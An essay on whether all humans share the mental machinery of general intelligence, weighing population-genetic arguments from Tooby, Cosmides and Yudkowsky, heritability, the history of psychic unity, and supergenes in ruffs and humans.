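# Whether All Humans Share the Machinery of General Intelligence, and Whether That Makes Human Scientists Natural General Intelligences

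## What general intelligence means, and the argument in outline

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and reason in a very wide range of fields, including fields that the mind did not evolve for. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls humans the textbook example. Some humans can do quantum mechanics, for instance, although their hunter-gatherer ancestors never practised it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore often point to scientists when they explain what a generally intelligent machine would be. One definition they use is having the basic mental machinery needed to reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as a human. A natural general intelligence is a mind that has general intelligence because it evolved, rather than because someone built it.

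Using scientists as the example of general intelligence raises the question of whether people who could never do physics have it too. Many people never get past school physics, and some of them would probably fail a university course however long they tried. Hardly anyone would say that these people lack general intelligence. They may speak two languages, repair engines and follow the plot of a long novel, which is far more than a chimpanzee can learn. A common answer is that the physicist and the person who fails physics have the same mental machinery, so general intelligence belongs to the species and not to a gifted few. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a "village idiot", provided that no mutation has knocked out part of the villager's.

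The reply depends on four separate premises, and the term "general intelligence" must keep one meaning throughout, which in practice it often does not.

### Three things with one name

For the purposes of the reply, general intelligence is a capacity of the human species. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, a reference entry on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, introduces it by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large, but humans learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The entry also contrasts humans with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. AlphaGo could plan among legal moves, but it could never have thought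 of tiring out its opponent with a phone call in the night, because it could learn nothing about phones or people. Human intelligence is general in the sense that it is much more general than a chimpanzee's, but it still has limits. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier task.

Psychologists who study test scores usually use "general intelligence" in a different sense, to mean a statistical factor called the g factor, or g, which IQ tests try to measure. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. Students' marks in French and English, for instance, had a correlation of 0.67, so marks in one subject account for about 45 per cent (0.67 squared) of the variation in the other (LessWrong's entry mistakenly gives 67 per cent). Spearman also computed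 a single score, reflecting g, from all the results together, and its correlation with French was higher, at 0.88.

The g factor measures how people differ, so it leaves out what they have in common. In LessWrong's analogy, an engineer who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeon turns most tightly. According to the entry, g is some evidence for a general capacity, but much weaker evidence than the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

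In debates about whether AI is already generally intelligent, "general intelligence" often means a level of achievement. One proposal is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes another scheme, in which the tiers of evidence rise from basic literacy and adequate conversation to olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving. Its inventors do not require mastery of everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their further point that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current AI systems supply. That is true, since we accept that a neighbour can think without asking for an olympiad medal, and it is another form of the puzzle about physics.

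An example shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose that from tomorrow everyone on earth gets the same high score on every mental test. General intelligence in the sense of g would disappear, because g is a pattern in the differences between people, and without differences there is no correlation to compute. The species' capacity would remain, and people would go on learning chemistry and Portuguese as before. High achievement would remain too, since far more people than now would clear a high bar. The argument about scientists concerns the capacity, so evidence about g or achievement bears on it only indirectly.

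In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that there is any general intelligence, artificial or natural. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), cognitive scientists who met in New Mexico that year made the narrower objections that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition and that measures such as IQ account for only a sliver of natural abilities. Both objections are compatible with humans sharing a capacity for general intelligence. But if Gopnik is right, no such capacity exists, and human scientists cannot be natural general intelligences.

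### Having a mechanism, running it well, and what it has learned

"Machinery" here means a mind's cognitive architecture, which is the set of mental mechanisms it has and the way they connect. It doesn't include how well each mechanism runs or what it has learned. For example, nearly every child has the mechanisms needed to pick up a language from the talk around it. Some children learn faster than others and end up with larger vocabularies, and whether a child ends up speaking Finnish or Tamil depends on where it grows up. So two adults who cannot understand each other's speech may have the same architecture, and so may a halting speaker and a fluent one. But a person who loses the ability to speak because of a stroke has lost part of a mechanism.

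There may be no clear answer to whether someone who is very bad at a task lacks the mechanism for it or has one that works very badly. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay mentions that perhaps 2 per cent of people are "face blind", meaning they have great trouble recognising faces, and suspects there are a few grades between them and everyone else.

People also disagree about what the mechanisms are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes a research programme, dating from the late 1980s, whose members think the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of specialised mechanisms. One might recognise emotional expressions, and another might remember where edible plants grow. They think all humans share this architecture, but they reject the idea that the mind is an all-purpose problem solver. They expect people to be rather bad at chess and logic exams, because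 no ancestor had to face them. So some of the best-known defenders of shared machinery doubt that it is general, and anyone who uses their case for universality needs a separate argument for generality.

### Inherited and heritable

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that helps direct development. Many genes come in alternative versions, called alleles. New alleles arise by mutation, which is a change in the DNA, such as a copying error. People carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. When the body makes eggs or sperm, it shuffles the two sets and passes on one copy of each gene. This shuffling, called recombination, means that a child never inherits a parent's combination of alleles whole. If carriers of one allele leave more offspring for long enough, that allele can replace all the others in the population (luck alone sometimes has the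 same effect). The allele has then reached fixation, and shuffling no longer affects that gene because every copy is the same. Human DNA sequences are more than 99 per cent identical from person to person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*.

It is easy to confuse what people inherit with what is heritable. Heritability is a statistic about differences. Geneticists take the variance of a trait in a population, V_P, and divide it into a part that goes with genetic differences, V_G, and a part that goes with differences in environment, V_E. In the simplest version (fuller ones add terms for genes that interact with one another or with the environment):

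V_P = V_G + V_E

heritability = V_G / V_P

Heritability lies between 0 and 1 and applies to one population in one environment. MedlinePlus, the health site of the US National Library of Medicine, explains that a heritability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variability in a trait across a population comes from genetic differences among its members. It does not mean, as people often assume, that genes cause 70 per cent of the trait.

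A trait can be produced by genes and still have a heritability of zero. Genes give practically everyone two legs. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which ten have lost a leg, all in accidents. Accidents cause all the variation in leg number, so the genetic variance, V_G, is zero, and so is the heritability. Real populations come close to this. The philosopher Ned Block (1996) makes the same point in *How Heritability Misleads about Race* with fingers and toes, whose number varies mostly because of accidents and problems in the womb, such as those caused by the drug thalidomide. Discover's *Genetic vs. heritable trait* likewise describes finger number as inherited but not heritable.

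A trait can also be highly heritable without being fixed by the genes. Block observes that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it correlated with a difference in chromosomes, though no gene codes for earrings. He thinks IQ, too, is heritable without being fixed by the genes. Studies within white populations in the United States and northern Europe put its heritability at around 60 per cent, but the average score of Dutch eighteen-year-olds rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982, much too fast for a change in genes to explain.

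Heritability estimates therefore cannot settle whether people share their machinery. Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins share about half, so in a standard formula researchers subtract the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and double the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correlations for height are 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. A mechanism that every twin in the study has in the same form adds nothing to the difference between the two correlations, so a heritability of 0.8 for some mental skill is compatible with everyone having the same architecture. A heritability of zero would not prove that they do, since native language has a heritability of zero even though it differs from person to person.

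### The "psychic unity of mankind"

The idea that people everywhere have the same kind of mind is much older than the genetics. Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind* traces it at least to the ancient Greeks and credits its place in anthropology to Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a German ship's doctor turned ethnographer who set out his views in a three-volume work in 1860. Baldus and Köpping, in two encyclopedia articles titled *Bastian, Adolf*, explain that he thought a fairly small number of "elementary ideas" lay beneath the religions, institutions and techniques of every people, and that surroundings and history turned these into the "folk ideas" of a particular group. Psychic unity was his explanation for why the elementary ideas were the same everywhere. The biologist Ernst Haeckel opposed him, believing that the main human races had descended from different ape-like species.

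In 1902, Livingston Farrand described the "psychological unity of man" as widely accepted and as the working basis of most modern ethnology. He was introducing *The Basis of Social Relations* (Brinton, 1902), a posthumous book by the American anthropologist Daniel Brinton. The doctrine's champions still ranked peoples. Brinton wrote of mental traits that divide races and tribes "quite sharply" from their neighbours. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Human Progress and Cultural Evolution*, the English anthropologist Edward Tylor held that all people had the same basic capabilities but still saw "primitive" cultures as childlike. Lancaster University notes that anthropologists today generally accept psychic unity, but that it now plays only a small part in their theories.

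Bastian and his successors reasoned by comparing the customs of different peoples. The modern argument starts from sexual reproduction and applies to individuals. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) took this step in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* by asking what recombination does to complex traits. The older evidence gives the modern argument little support, because similar myths in Peru and Fiji do not show that two neighbours in Lima have the same machinery.

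### The argument, and what would defeat it

The modern argument relies on the notion of a complex adaptation, an evolved trait with many interdependent parts that needs many genes working together, such as the eye. Spelled out in full, it has six steps:

1. Premise: complex inherited machinery is nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species.
2. Premise: a new mutation can disable such machinery within a generation but cannot add to it.
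3. Premise: scientific reasoning rests on machinery of this kind.
4. Premise: having the machinery is what makes a mind generally intelligent.
5. Interim conclusion, from 1, 2 and 3: scientists and other people differ in degree, learning and circumstances, not in machinery.
6. Conclusion, from 4 and 5: nearly every human, scientist or not, is a natural general intelligence.

Premise 1 would fail in a way that matters to the argument if humans had several mental morphs, distinct forms within one species, each with its own coordinated design. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay point out that other species do maintain several forms at once, and that natural selection can preserve a type because it is rare. Yudkowsky grants one exception, the two sexes. A supergene, a block of neighbouring genes that recombination does not break up, might in principle hold other such designs together. The premise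 would also fail if some human population had lived apart long enough to evolve its own mental machinery.

Premise 2 rules out the possibility that a few scientists carry new machinery that has not had time to spread. To refute it, a critic would need to find a single mutation that gives its carrier a new, working mental mechanism with several coordinated parts. A mutation that makes an old mechanism run faster would not be enough. Under the premise, a mutation can still disable a mechanism, and some people in any generation carry mutations that do, so the conclusion includes the word "nearly".

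Premise 3 could be wrong in at least two ways. Scientific reasoning might consist mostly of techniques that societies have accumulated and schools teach, such as algebra and the controlled experiment, and depend little on inherited machinery. Or it might depend on a lucky combination of common alleles, each with a small effect, which recombination brings together in a few people and separates again in their children. The machinery could then be universal but not enough for science.

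The interim conclusion follows if premises 1 to 3 are true, but researchers could also test it directly. If they found a mechanism in the brains of great physicists that healthy people of ordinary ability lack, the conclusion would be false, and so would at least one of the premises. A very large difference in degree would not make the conclusion false, but it might make it less interesting than it sounds.

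No experiment alone can refute premise 4, because the premise is partly a decision about what "general intelligence" means. It fails if general intelligence is a level of achievement, since a person can have the machinery and achieve very little. It also fails if Gopnik is right. A defender of the premise also has to say whether a mind that has every mechanism, but has never learned anything because of illness, counts as generally intelligent.

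The final conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails. Someone who rejects premise 3 outright can still call nearly every human generally intelligent because of what ordinary people learn outside science, such as a trade or the rules of a new card game. The conclusion itself would be refuted by evidence that most people, even with good teaching and plenty of time, cannot learn in fields far from anything their ancestors dealt with.

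## Why complex inherited machinery should be nearly universal

The case for premise 1 comes from population genetics and applies to livers as much as to minds. A complex trait depends on many genes. In each generation, sexual reproduction separates genes that were together in a parent, so a species can keep the trait only if nearly all its members have the genes for it.

### Keeping a design and building one

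Tooby and Cosmides estimate that hundreds or thousands of genes help build a complex adaptation such as an organ, and even bacteria depend on coordinated sets of more than 50. The products of these genes have to fit together, like the parts of a car engine. Changing the shape of almost any part will stop the engine, because the parts around it fit only the old shape.

If the genes for complex machinery differed from person to person, sexual reproduction would constantly combine parts that don't work together. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare the result to an engine built from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts. Each make runs well by itself, but the mixture doesn't fit together. If an engine had 100 parts and each came at random from one make or the other, the chance of getting all 100 from a single make would be less than one in a billion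 billion billion. But if both parents have genes for the same design, their child inherits that design no matter which parent supplies each part.

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* reaches the same conclusion from how a species acquires the design in the first place. A gene that works only together with another gene is an advantage only where the other gene is common, just as a fur coat is an advantage only where the weather is cold. If gene B depends on gene A, selection will do little for B until A has spread. Once both are common, a gene C that depends on both can spread too. By the time dozens of genes support the trait, the early ones have long been in everybody. They have also become hard to replace, because a new version of A might do A's job better and still fail if B and C don't work with it. Some of the genes that direct human embryonic development have recognisable counterparts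 in fruit flies, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that such genes are hard to replace.

Tooby and Cosmides explain why a complex design could not stay confined to a minority, and Yudkowsky explains why the design would have been common from early on. The main objection to premise 1 weakens Yudkowsky's argument much more than theirs.

Both versions assume that mental mechanisms, like engines, have many interdependent parts. Tooby and Cosmides support this largely with the experience of people who tried to build such mechanisms. AI researchers found that a program needed intricate procedures even to move half a dozen blocks around a small area, although seeing an object feels effortless. This is good evidence that seeing and handling things are complicated tasks, but weaker evidence that the solutions are inherited, since later programs learned such procedures from data. Premise 1 also does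 not cover a mental trait that depends on only one or two genes, however important the trait may be.

### The arithmetic of a full set

Let p be the share of people who have a working version of a required gene, and let n be the number of required genes. If people inherit these genes independently of one another, then

share of people with the full set = pⁿ

Yudkowsky considers six genes that are useful only together, each carried by 10 per cent of the population. One person in a million (0.1⁶) then has all six. Someone with one of the genes has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having the other five, so the gene hardly ever benefits its carrier.

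Even the one person in a million can't easily pass the advantage on. Suppose this person has a single copy of each of the six genes, all on different chromosomes, and has children with someone who has none of them. Each child has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting any given gene, and a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting all six.

The 10 per cent could instead refer to copies of the gene, of which everyone has two. In that case 19 per cent of people have at least one copy. If one copy of each gene is enough, about one person in 21,000 has the full set. That is nearly 50 times as often as before, but still very rare.

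Even if every gene a complex design needs is very common, many people may lack at least one of them. If a design needs 100 genes, and each occurs independently in 99 per cent of people, only about 37 per cent of people have all of them. If each gene occurs in 99.9 per cent of people, the figure rises to about 90 per cent, but for a design that needs 1,000 such genes it is again about 37 per cent.

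Premise 1 can hold even though mutation keeps producing broken copies of every gene, because for many genes one working copy is enough. If 1 per cent of the copies of each gene are broken, only one person in 10,000 has two broken copies of a particular gene, and about 99 per cent of people have at least one working copy of all 100 genes. The whole design can therefore be nearly universal even though about 87 per cent of people carry a broken copy of at least one of those genes.

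### Selection on averages

Recombination also affects what selection can preserve. In *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition from allele to genotype selection*, Neher and Shraiman (2009) simulated populations in which many genes interact and individuals can either clone themselves or mate. In one comparison with 500 individuals, when mating produced a tenth of the offspring, a few successful combinations of genes multiplied and soon filled the population with competing clones. When mating produced 40 per cent, no combination lasted long. The switch between these outcomes was abrupt, and the share of mating at which it occurred depended on how strongly the genes interacted.

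When mating is rare, a mediocre allele can spread because it happens to belong to a successful combination, but frequent mating makes each allele spread or disappear according to its average effect across all the combinations in which it occurs. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* describes a theory based on this difference, in which sex favours "mixable" alleles, which do well in many different genetic surroundings, over the alleles that make up any single best combination.

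In the simulations, a combination of genes could survive only if it multiplied faster than mating broke it up. Humans are at the high end of mating frequency, since every child has two parents. The exception that matters for humans is genes that lie close together on a chromosome, which shuffling separates less often. Neher and Shraiman found that clusters of interacting genes could stay together as blocks, which raises the possibility of supergenes.

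### Can a gene spread before its partner is common?

Tim Tyler, commenting under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, objects that gene A does not have to be nearly universal before gene B can spread. If 20 per cent of the population has A, B helps a fifth of its carriers. Selection for B is then five times weaker than if everyone had A, but may still be strong enough for B to spread. Tyler adds the condition that B must do no harm in people who lack A.

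Suppose people with both A and B leave 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else. If 20 per cent of people have A, B's average advantage is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. B then needs roughly 920 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, compared with about 190 if everyone had A. On an evolutionary timescale, this only delays B's spread.

But an average advantage can be so small that chance outweighs it. Some people have more children than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, so alleles can become more or less common by chance. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, selection determines what happens to an allele only if population size times the allele's advantage is greater than 1; otherwise chance does. Population size here means "effective" population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population in which chance would have as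 strong an effect as it does in the real one. *The Case for Junk DNA* notes that this is typically much lower than the number of individuals alive.

For an effective population of 10,000, an allele therefore needs an average advantage of more than 0.01 per cent. The table shows how the average advantage falls as the allele requires more partner genes, assuming that the full advantage is 5 per cent and each partner is present in 10 per cent of people.

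| Required partners | Average advantage | Population size × advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 500 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.00005% | 0.005 |

Selection is effective with one or two uncommon partners but too weak with three. With five, the advantage is 200 times too small. The exact population size hardly matters for Tyler's example or for the bottom row. *Is there still evolution in the human population?* gives estimates for humans ranging from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. An advantage of 1 per cent is enough even in a population of 300, while one of 0.00005 per cent would need a population of more than two million.

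Tyler is right, then, that Yudkowsky overstates the case. The next part of a trait can start to spread while an earlier part is still spreading, and at any time some members of a species may have a working trait of two or three parts that the others lack. But this does not normally last. As B becomes more common, A becomes more valuable, and once everyone has B, A is worth the full 5 per cent to every carrier. Each gene therefore speeds the spread of the other, and nearly everyone ends up with both.

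The objection is stronger if something holds A at 20 per cent indefinitely. B can still spread to everyone. A further gene C, which needs both A and B, then depends on only one uncommon gene, so its average advantage is again 1 per cent. The same is true of D, E and all later additions. A species could therefore build up a trait of any complexity that only a fifth of its members display. Every gene for it would be universal except A, which would act as a switch. Recombination does rule out a design that requires many genes that are all uncommon at the same time. Tooby and Cosmides accept that single-gene switches exist, sex being the obvious case, so whether humans have other morphs of this kind depends on whether anything would keep such a switch from spreading to everyone or dying out.

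Tyler's condition about harm also matters. With A at 20 per cent, 80 per cent of B's carriers lack A. If B reduces their number of offspring by more than 1.25 per cent, that loss outweighs the benefit to carriers who have A, and B declines.

### When each part does harm alone

The hardest case is an adaptation in which every part does harm without the others. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, note that recombination can help by bringing together mutations from different individuals, or hinder by breaking up a combination that works. Which effect is stronger depends on how common the mutations are. Rare mutations nearly always occur separately, and selection removes them. An individual who has them all will almost certainly mate with someone who doesn't, and will have badly adapted offspring. *Mating system and speciation I*,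 a modelling paper, finds that recombination strongly impedes the spread of such mutations, but much less so in species that mostly fertilise themselves, where the two sets of genes are already nearly alike.

Hidden mutations may offer a way around this obstacle. Trotter, Weissman and colleagues (2013), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation*, modelled mutations that have almost no effect until stress from a changed environment exposes them. Selection barely affects these mutations while they are hidden, so some become fairly common by chance. When the environment changes, a few may already be common enough for recombination to assemble the full set more often than it breaks it up. Any particular set is still very unlikely to succeed, but there are many possible sets, with around 100 million four-part combinations expected under values they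 consider plausible for fruit flies. If the population was large enough and hidden mutations arose often enough, more than half of the adaptations that took over in the model had two or more parts.

This makes complex adaptations easier to start than Yudkowsky's gene-by-gene account suggests, though the result depends on a guess about how many of the combinations would be useful. For premise 1, the important detail is that Trotter and colleagues counted a run as a success only when every individual carried two copies of every required mutation. Each run continued until the new design had replaced the old one throughout the population or one of its mutations had died out, so they did not test whether some other kind of selection could hold the new design at an intermediate frequency.

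### Why people still differ genetically

People's genes vary more than we would expect if complex designs are so uniform. According to Tooby and Cosmides, 60 to 75 per cent of human proteins are the same in everyone, and the other 25 to 40 per cent come in several versions. Selection normally removes variation, so something must be supplying new variation or protecting the old.

Their main explanation is disease. A pathogen species may go through nearly a million generations in the lifetime of a single human host, adapting to that person's particular proteins. If people reproduced by cloning, a strain that had adapted to a mother would be equally well adapted to all her children. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of proteins, so the pathogens have to adapt again. This protects children only if people's proteins differ. Pathogens also preserve these differences, because they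 adapt to whichever proteins are common and so give an advantage to people with rare ones. A rare allele spreads until it is common and then loses its advantage, so no allele ever replaces the rest.

Tooby and Cosmides use an analogy to explain how the body can vary enough to confuse pathogens and still keep a single design. Three houses have the same layout, but one is made of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't move on to the brick one, and ants that dig through the brick house's mortar can't digest wood. But the houses work the same way for the people who live in them, because the rooms are in the same places. Similarly, a pathogen depends on the proteins around it, while an organ works because of how its parts are arranged. Two versions of a protein can both do what the organ needs and still give a microbe quite different surroundings.

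Biologists have other theories of why sex exists. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* lists the parasite hypothesis as one of several and argues for its own. If the parasite hypothesis is wrong, premise 1 would lose an explanation of why there is so much harmless variation, but the arithmetic of recombination would stay the same.

New mutations are another source of variation. Everyone carries some harmful alleles that selection has not yet removed. Far fewer alleles are useful and still spreading, or useful only in certain places. The best-known local examples are the alleles that let adults in dairying cultures digest milk and the sickle-cell allele, which protects against malaria. Each of these adaptations depends on a single gene, so there is no combination of genes for recombination to break up.

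The houses illustrate how uniform design and varied proteins can go together, but they don't prove that human minds are like that. There is direct evidence of uniform design in the body. Tooby and Cosmides point out that any page of *Gray's Anatomy*, the standard anatomy textbook, describes people from all over the world. They admit that nobody can yet observe mental mechanisms this way, but infer that these are equally uniform because the same evolutionary forces shaped them. The inference is reasonable for mechanisms that have many interdependent parts.

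### What recombination leaves free to vary

Tooby and Cosmides sort the ways in which a complex system can vary into four kinds:

- **Superficial variation** makes no difference to how the system works, like the colour of a radiator hose.
- **Limited functional variation** makes one part, or a few parts, work somewhat better or worse while the rest carry on as before.
- **Disruptive variation** changes a part so much that the system fails.
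- **Radical but coordinated variation** changes a whole set of parts at once so that they still fit together, as when a manufacturer brings out a new model.

Engineers often redesign many parts together, but random mutation would almost never produce twenty matching changes at once. If it did, recombination would separate them within a few generations. Mutations that disrupt the machinery arise all the time, but selection tends to remove them. Superficial variation can build up freely, and limited functional variation can also persist, since an allele that makes a part slightly faster or more sensitive has that effect whatever other alleles the person has.

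Recombination can even help with alleles of this last sort. *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* reports simulations in which each favourable allele was useful regardless of the others. Selection made these alleles more common one at a time, and recombination then gathered more and more of them into the same individuals. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction with birds, which all have wings but differ slightly in how smooth their feathers are. The argument does not establish how large a difference many small ones can add up to.

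Such differences should appear in every part of the mind. Tooby and Cosmides mention reflexes, verbal skill, activity level and memory for different kinds of things. They suggest picturing a population of identical people, each of whom then receives 10,000 microscopic lesions at random places in the brain and a few larger ones. The small lesions stand for ordinary genetic diversity, which makes people differ slightly in almost everything. The larger ones stand for mutations or unlucky combinations of genes that do real damage. Variation should be greatest where selection has been weakest, so people differ more in the colour of hat they like than in their wish to keep breathing.

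A difference of degree can also look like a difference in kind. Suppose everyone has a mechanism for learning to fear snakes, which switches on when a person sees others react to a snake with fear. Genetic differences may affect how much fear a person must see in others before it switches on. Two children watch the same frightened adult, and one develops a lifelong phobia while the other is never afraid. A psychologist who recorded only whether each child feared snakes might wrongly conclude that the second child lacked the mechanism, rather than that the child's mechanism had a higher threshold.

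## Whether one species can contain several kinds of mind

A queen ant and a worker of the same species can differ so much in body and behaviour that they look like separate species. Yet every gene in a worker has been in queens in earlier generations, and a female larva's diet determines whether she becomes a queen or a worker. A species can therefore contain several designs, or morphs, even if all its members have the same genes.

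### Cues and switches

Diet is an environmental cue. In alligators and silverside fish, the temperature at which the eggs develop decides the sex of the young. Mammals use a genetic switch instead. A gene called SRY on the Y chromosome starts male development, but it does not contain the instructions for building a male body. Hundreds or thousands of other genes do the building, and women have nearly all of them. (Tooby and Cosmides, writing in 1990, named a different gene on the same chromosome as the switch.)

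Tooby and Cosmides expect evolution to favour environmental cues over genetic switches for most psychological differences. An animal that becomes aggressive only where passive animals get hurt will usually do better than one whose genes commit it to aggression from conception. A genetic switch makes more sense when development has to start before the animal can sample its surroundings, as with mammalian sex organs. They add that a strategy requiring a long period of learning might also need early commitment. This could apply to science, which takes a great deal of learning.

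Suppose everyone had the genes for a scientist's mental machinery, but a switch turned them on in only one person in fifty. Premise 1 would be true of people's genes but not of their minds, because the machinery would never develop in most people. The argument about scientists depends on nearly everyone having the working mechanisms, so it also requires that no such switch exist. Sex is the one well-established genetic switch between human designs, and people of both sexes become physicists.

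### The ruff

Tooby and Cosmides also considered a more direct arrangement, in which all the genes for a female sit in one block that only females inherit and recombination never breaks up. They thought this would be good engineering but that genetic systems do not work that way. They wrote that alternative strategies "cannot, in principle, be coded for by suites of genes" that differ from person to person. Their argument rests on recombination, so it should apply to any animal that reproduces sexually.

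The ruff, a wading bird, comes close to the arrangement they ruled out. Its males take three forms, and each male keeps the same form for life. In the breeding season the males gather at display grounds, where females choose mates. Between 80 and 95 per cent of males are "independents", which are large, mostly have dark ruffs and head tufts, and fight over small territories. "Satellites" are slightly smaller and usually white. They hold no territory but display submissively beside an independent, and mate when he is distracted. Fewer than 1 per cent of males are "faeders", which are small, look like females and use the disguise to sneak matings.

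The difference between the forms comes from an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has broken out and rejoined back to front. It is about 4.5 million DNA letters long and about 3.8 million years old. Recombination swaps matching stretches between a pair of chromosomes, but a reversed stretch does not line up properly with an ordinary one. If a single swap happens inside the inversion, the resulting egg or sperm has some genes missing and others doubled. The inversion is therefore almost always inherited whole, with all its genes (estimates range from about 90 to 125).

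Independents have two ordinary copies of the block. Faeders have one ordinary copy and one inverted copy, and satellites have one ordinary copy and one mixed copy, which arose when an inverted block and an ordinary one exchanged pieces. Geneticists first dated this rare exchange to about 500,000 years ago, but *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it happened 70,000 years ago. Females can also carry the inverted and mixed versions, and *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* reports that those that do have lower testosterone.

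No living ruff is known to have two inverted copies. One end of the inversion falls in the middle of a gene that cells need in order to divide, so an embryo needs at least one ordinary copy to survive. In a captive flock, researchers tested 36 offspring whose parents each carried one faeder block. Ordinary inheritance would have given about nine birds with two copies, but there were none.

These deaths help to explain why the block has not spread to every ruff. Let q be the share of chromosomes that have the inverted block, and suppose that birds with one copy leave 1 + s times as many offspring as birds with none. While the block is rare, its carriers hardly ever mate with each other, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more of its copies end up in embryos that die. The two effects balance when

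q = s / (1 + 2s)

If one copy gives an advantage of 5 per cent, q settles at about 4.5 per cent, which means roughly 9 per cent of birds carry the block. Satellites make up 5 to 20 per cent of males, so an advantage of about this size would be enough to maintain them.

The ruff is a counterexample to the claim that such sets of genes are impossible in principle. Members of this one species can differ in a set of about 100 genes that has stayed together for millions of years and goes with coordinated differences in body, plumage and behaviour. But the set stays together only because the inversion prevents recombination in one part of one chromosome, so the ruff does not weaken the argument against such sets where recombination still operates.

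Another sentence from the 1990 paper holds up much better. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that, apart from genetic switches, "within a species, different designs emerge from the same genes". Every satellite and faeder still has a complete ordinary copy of the block. Loveland and colleagues compared gene activity in the brain, glands, liver and testes, and found 1,762 genes whose activity differed between faeders and independents. The block has only about 100 genes, so most of the 1,762 must lie elsewhere, in DNA that all three forms share.

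One gene in the block may be responsible for much of the difference. It makes an enzyme that converts testosterone into a weaker hormone, and in laboratory tests the faeders' version worked more than three times as efficiently as the independents' version. The gene is also very active in the blood of faeders and satellites, but almost inactive in the blood of independents. Faeders' and satellites' testes contain seven to eight times as much testosterone as those of independents, but very little of it circulates. Loveland and colleagues think this may explain the differences in aggression.

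A gene that removes a hormone changes what many shared genes do, so it is more like a switch than a design with a hundred parts. That gene is probably not the whole explanation, because a pigment gene in the same block is the most likely cause of the satellites' white feathers. Nobody yet knows how many of the 100 or so genes matter.

Like ruffs, white-throated sparrows have distinct forms that differ in plumage and behaviour. The sparrows have two, each found in both sexes, and *Genetic and Molecular Basis of Feather Diversity in Birds* describes a supergene in which more than 1,000 genes differ markedly between them. One version of the supergene has accumulated many harmful mutations, as usually happens when recombination stops. The ruff's block of genes has surprisingly few, according to McGrath (2023) in *Highlight*, so harmful mutations do not reliably prevent a species from having such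 forms.

### Large inversions in humans

In a footnote, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that there was no evidence that, say, 100 functional genes had ever joined into a supergene in humans. They expected at most a very small number of interacting genes to stay together, and only temporarily. Campoy, Puig and colleagues (2022) examined the two best candidates for human supergenes, both inversions, in *Genomic architecture and functional effects of potential human inversion supergenes*.

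The stronger candidate is 17q21.31, a region of chromosome 17 named for its position. It is a little under a million letters long and has two versions, H1 and the inverted H2. They differ by 2,568 variants, 17 of which alter proteins, in five genes. The inversion is also associated with changes in the activity of 29 genes in or near it, 13 of which code for proteins. In *Recurrent structural variation and recent turnover at the 17q21.31 locus in humans*, Sridharan, Lou and colleagues (2026) estimate that the two versions separated about 2.38 million years ago. Among more than 5,000 people from around the world, they detected only eight events in which a piece of one version had crossed into the other.

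The footnote was too strong, because a separation of more than two million years is hardly temporary. But as far as anyone knows, it was right that humans have nothing on the scale of the ruff's block, and no one has shown that the genes in 17q21.31 work together as parts of one adaptation.

Campoy and colleagues list reported links between H2 and a smaller surface area of the cerebral cortex, greater neuroticism, and lower cognitive ability, education and household income. Wang, Makowski and colleagues (2023), in *Chromosomal inversion polymorphisms shape human brain morphology*, measured the inversion's effects on brain shape in 33,018 adults of European ancestry. The largest effect was on the area of one part of the temporal lobe, where the inversion accounted for 0.86 per cent of the variance. This is a lot for a common genetic variant. But if a fifth of chromosomes have H2, people with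 two copies differ from people with none by only about a third of a standard deviation on average. The two groups overlap too heavily for anyone to sort people into H1 and H2 types by looking at their brains, whereas a birdwatcher can sort male ruffs by sight.

H2 also can't be a requirement for science, because hardly anyone in Japan carries it and people there do physics. It makes up 20 to 37 per cent of copies around the Mediterranean, less than 6 per cent in Africa, and almost none in East Asia.

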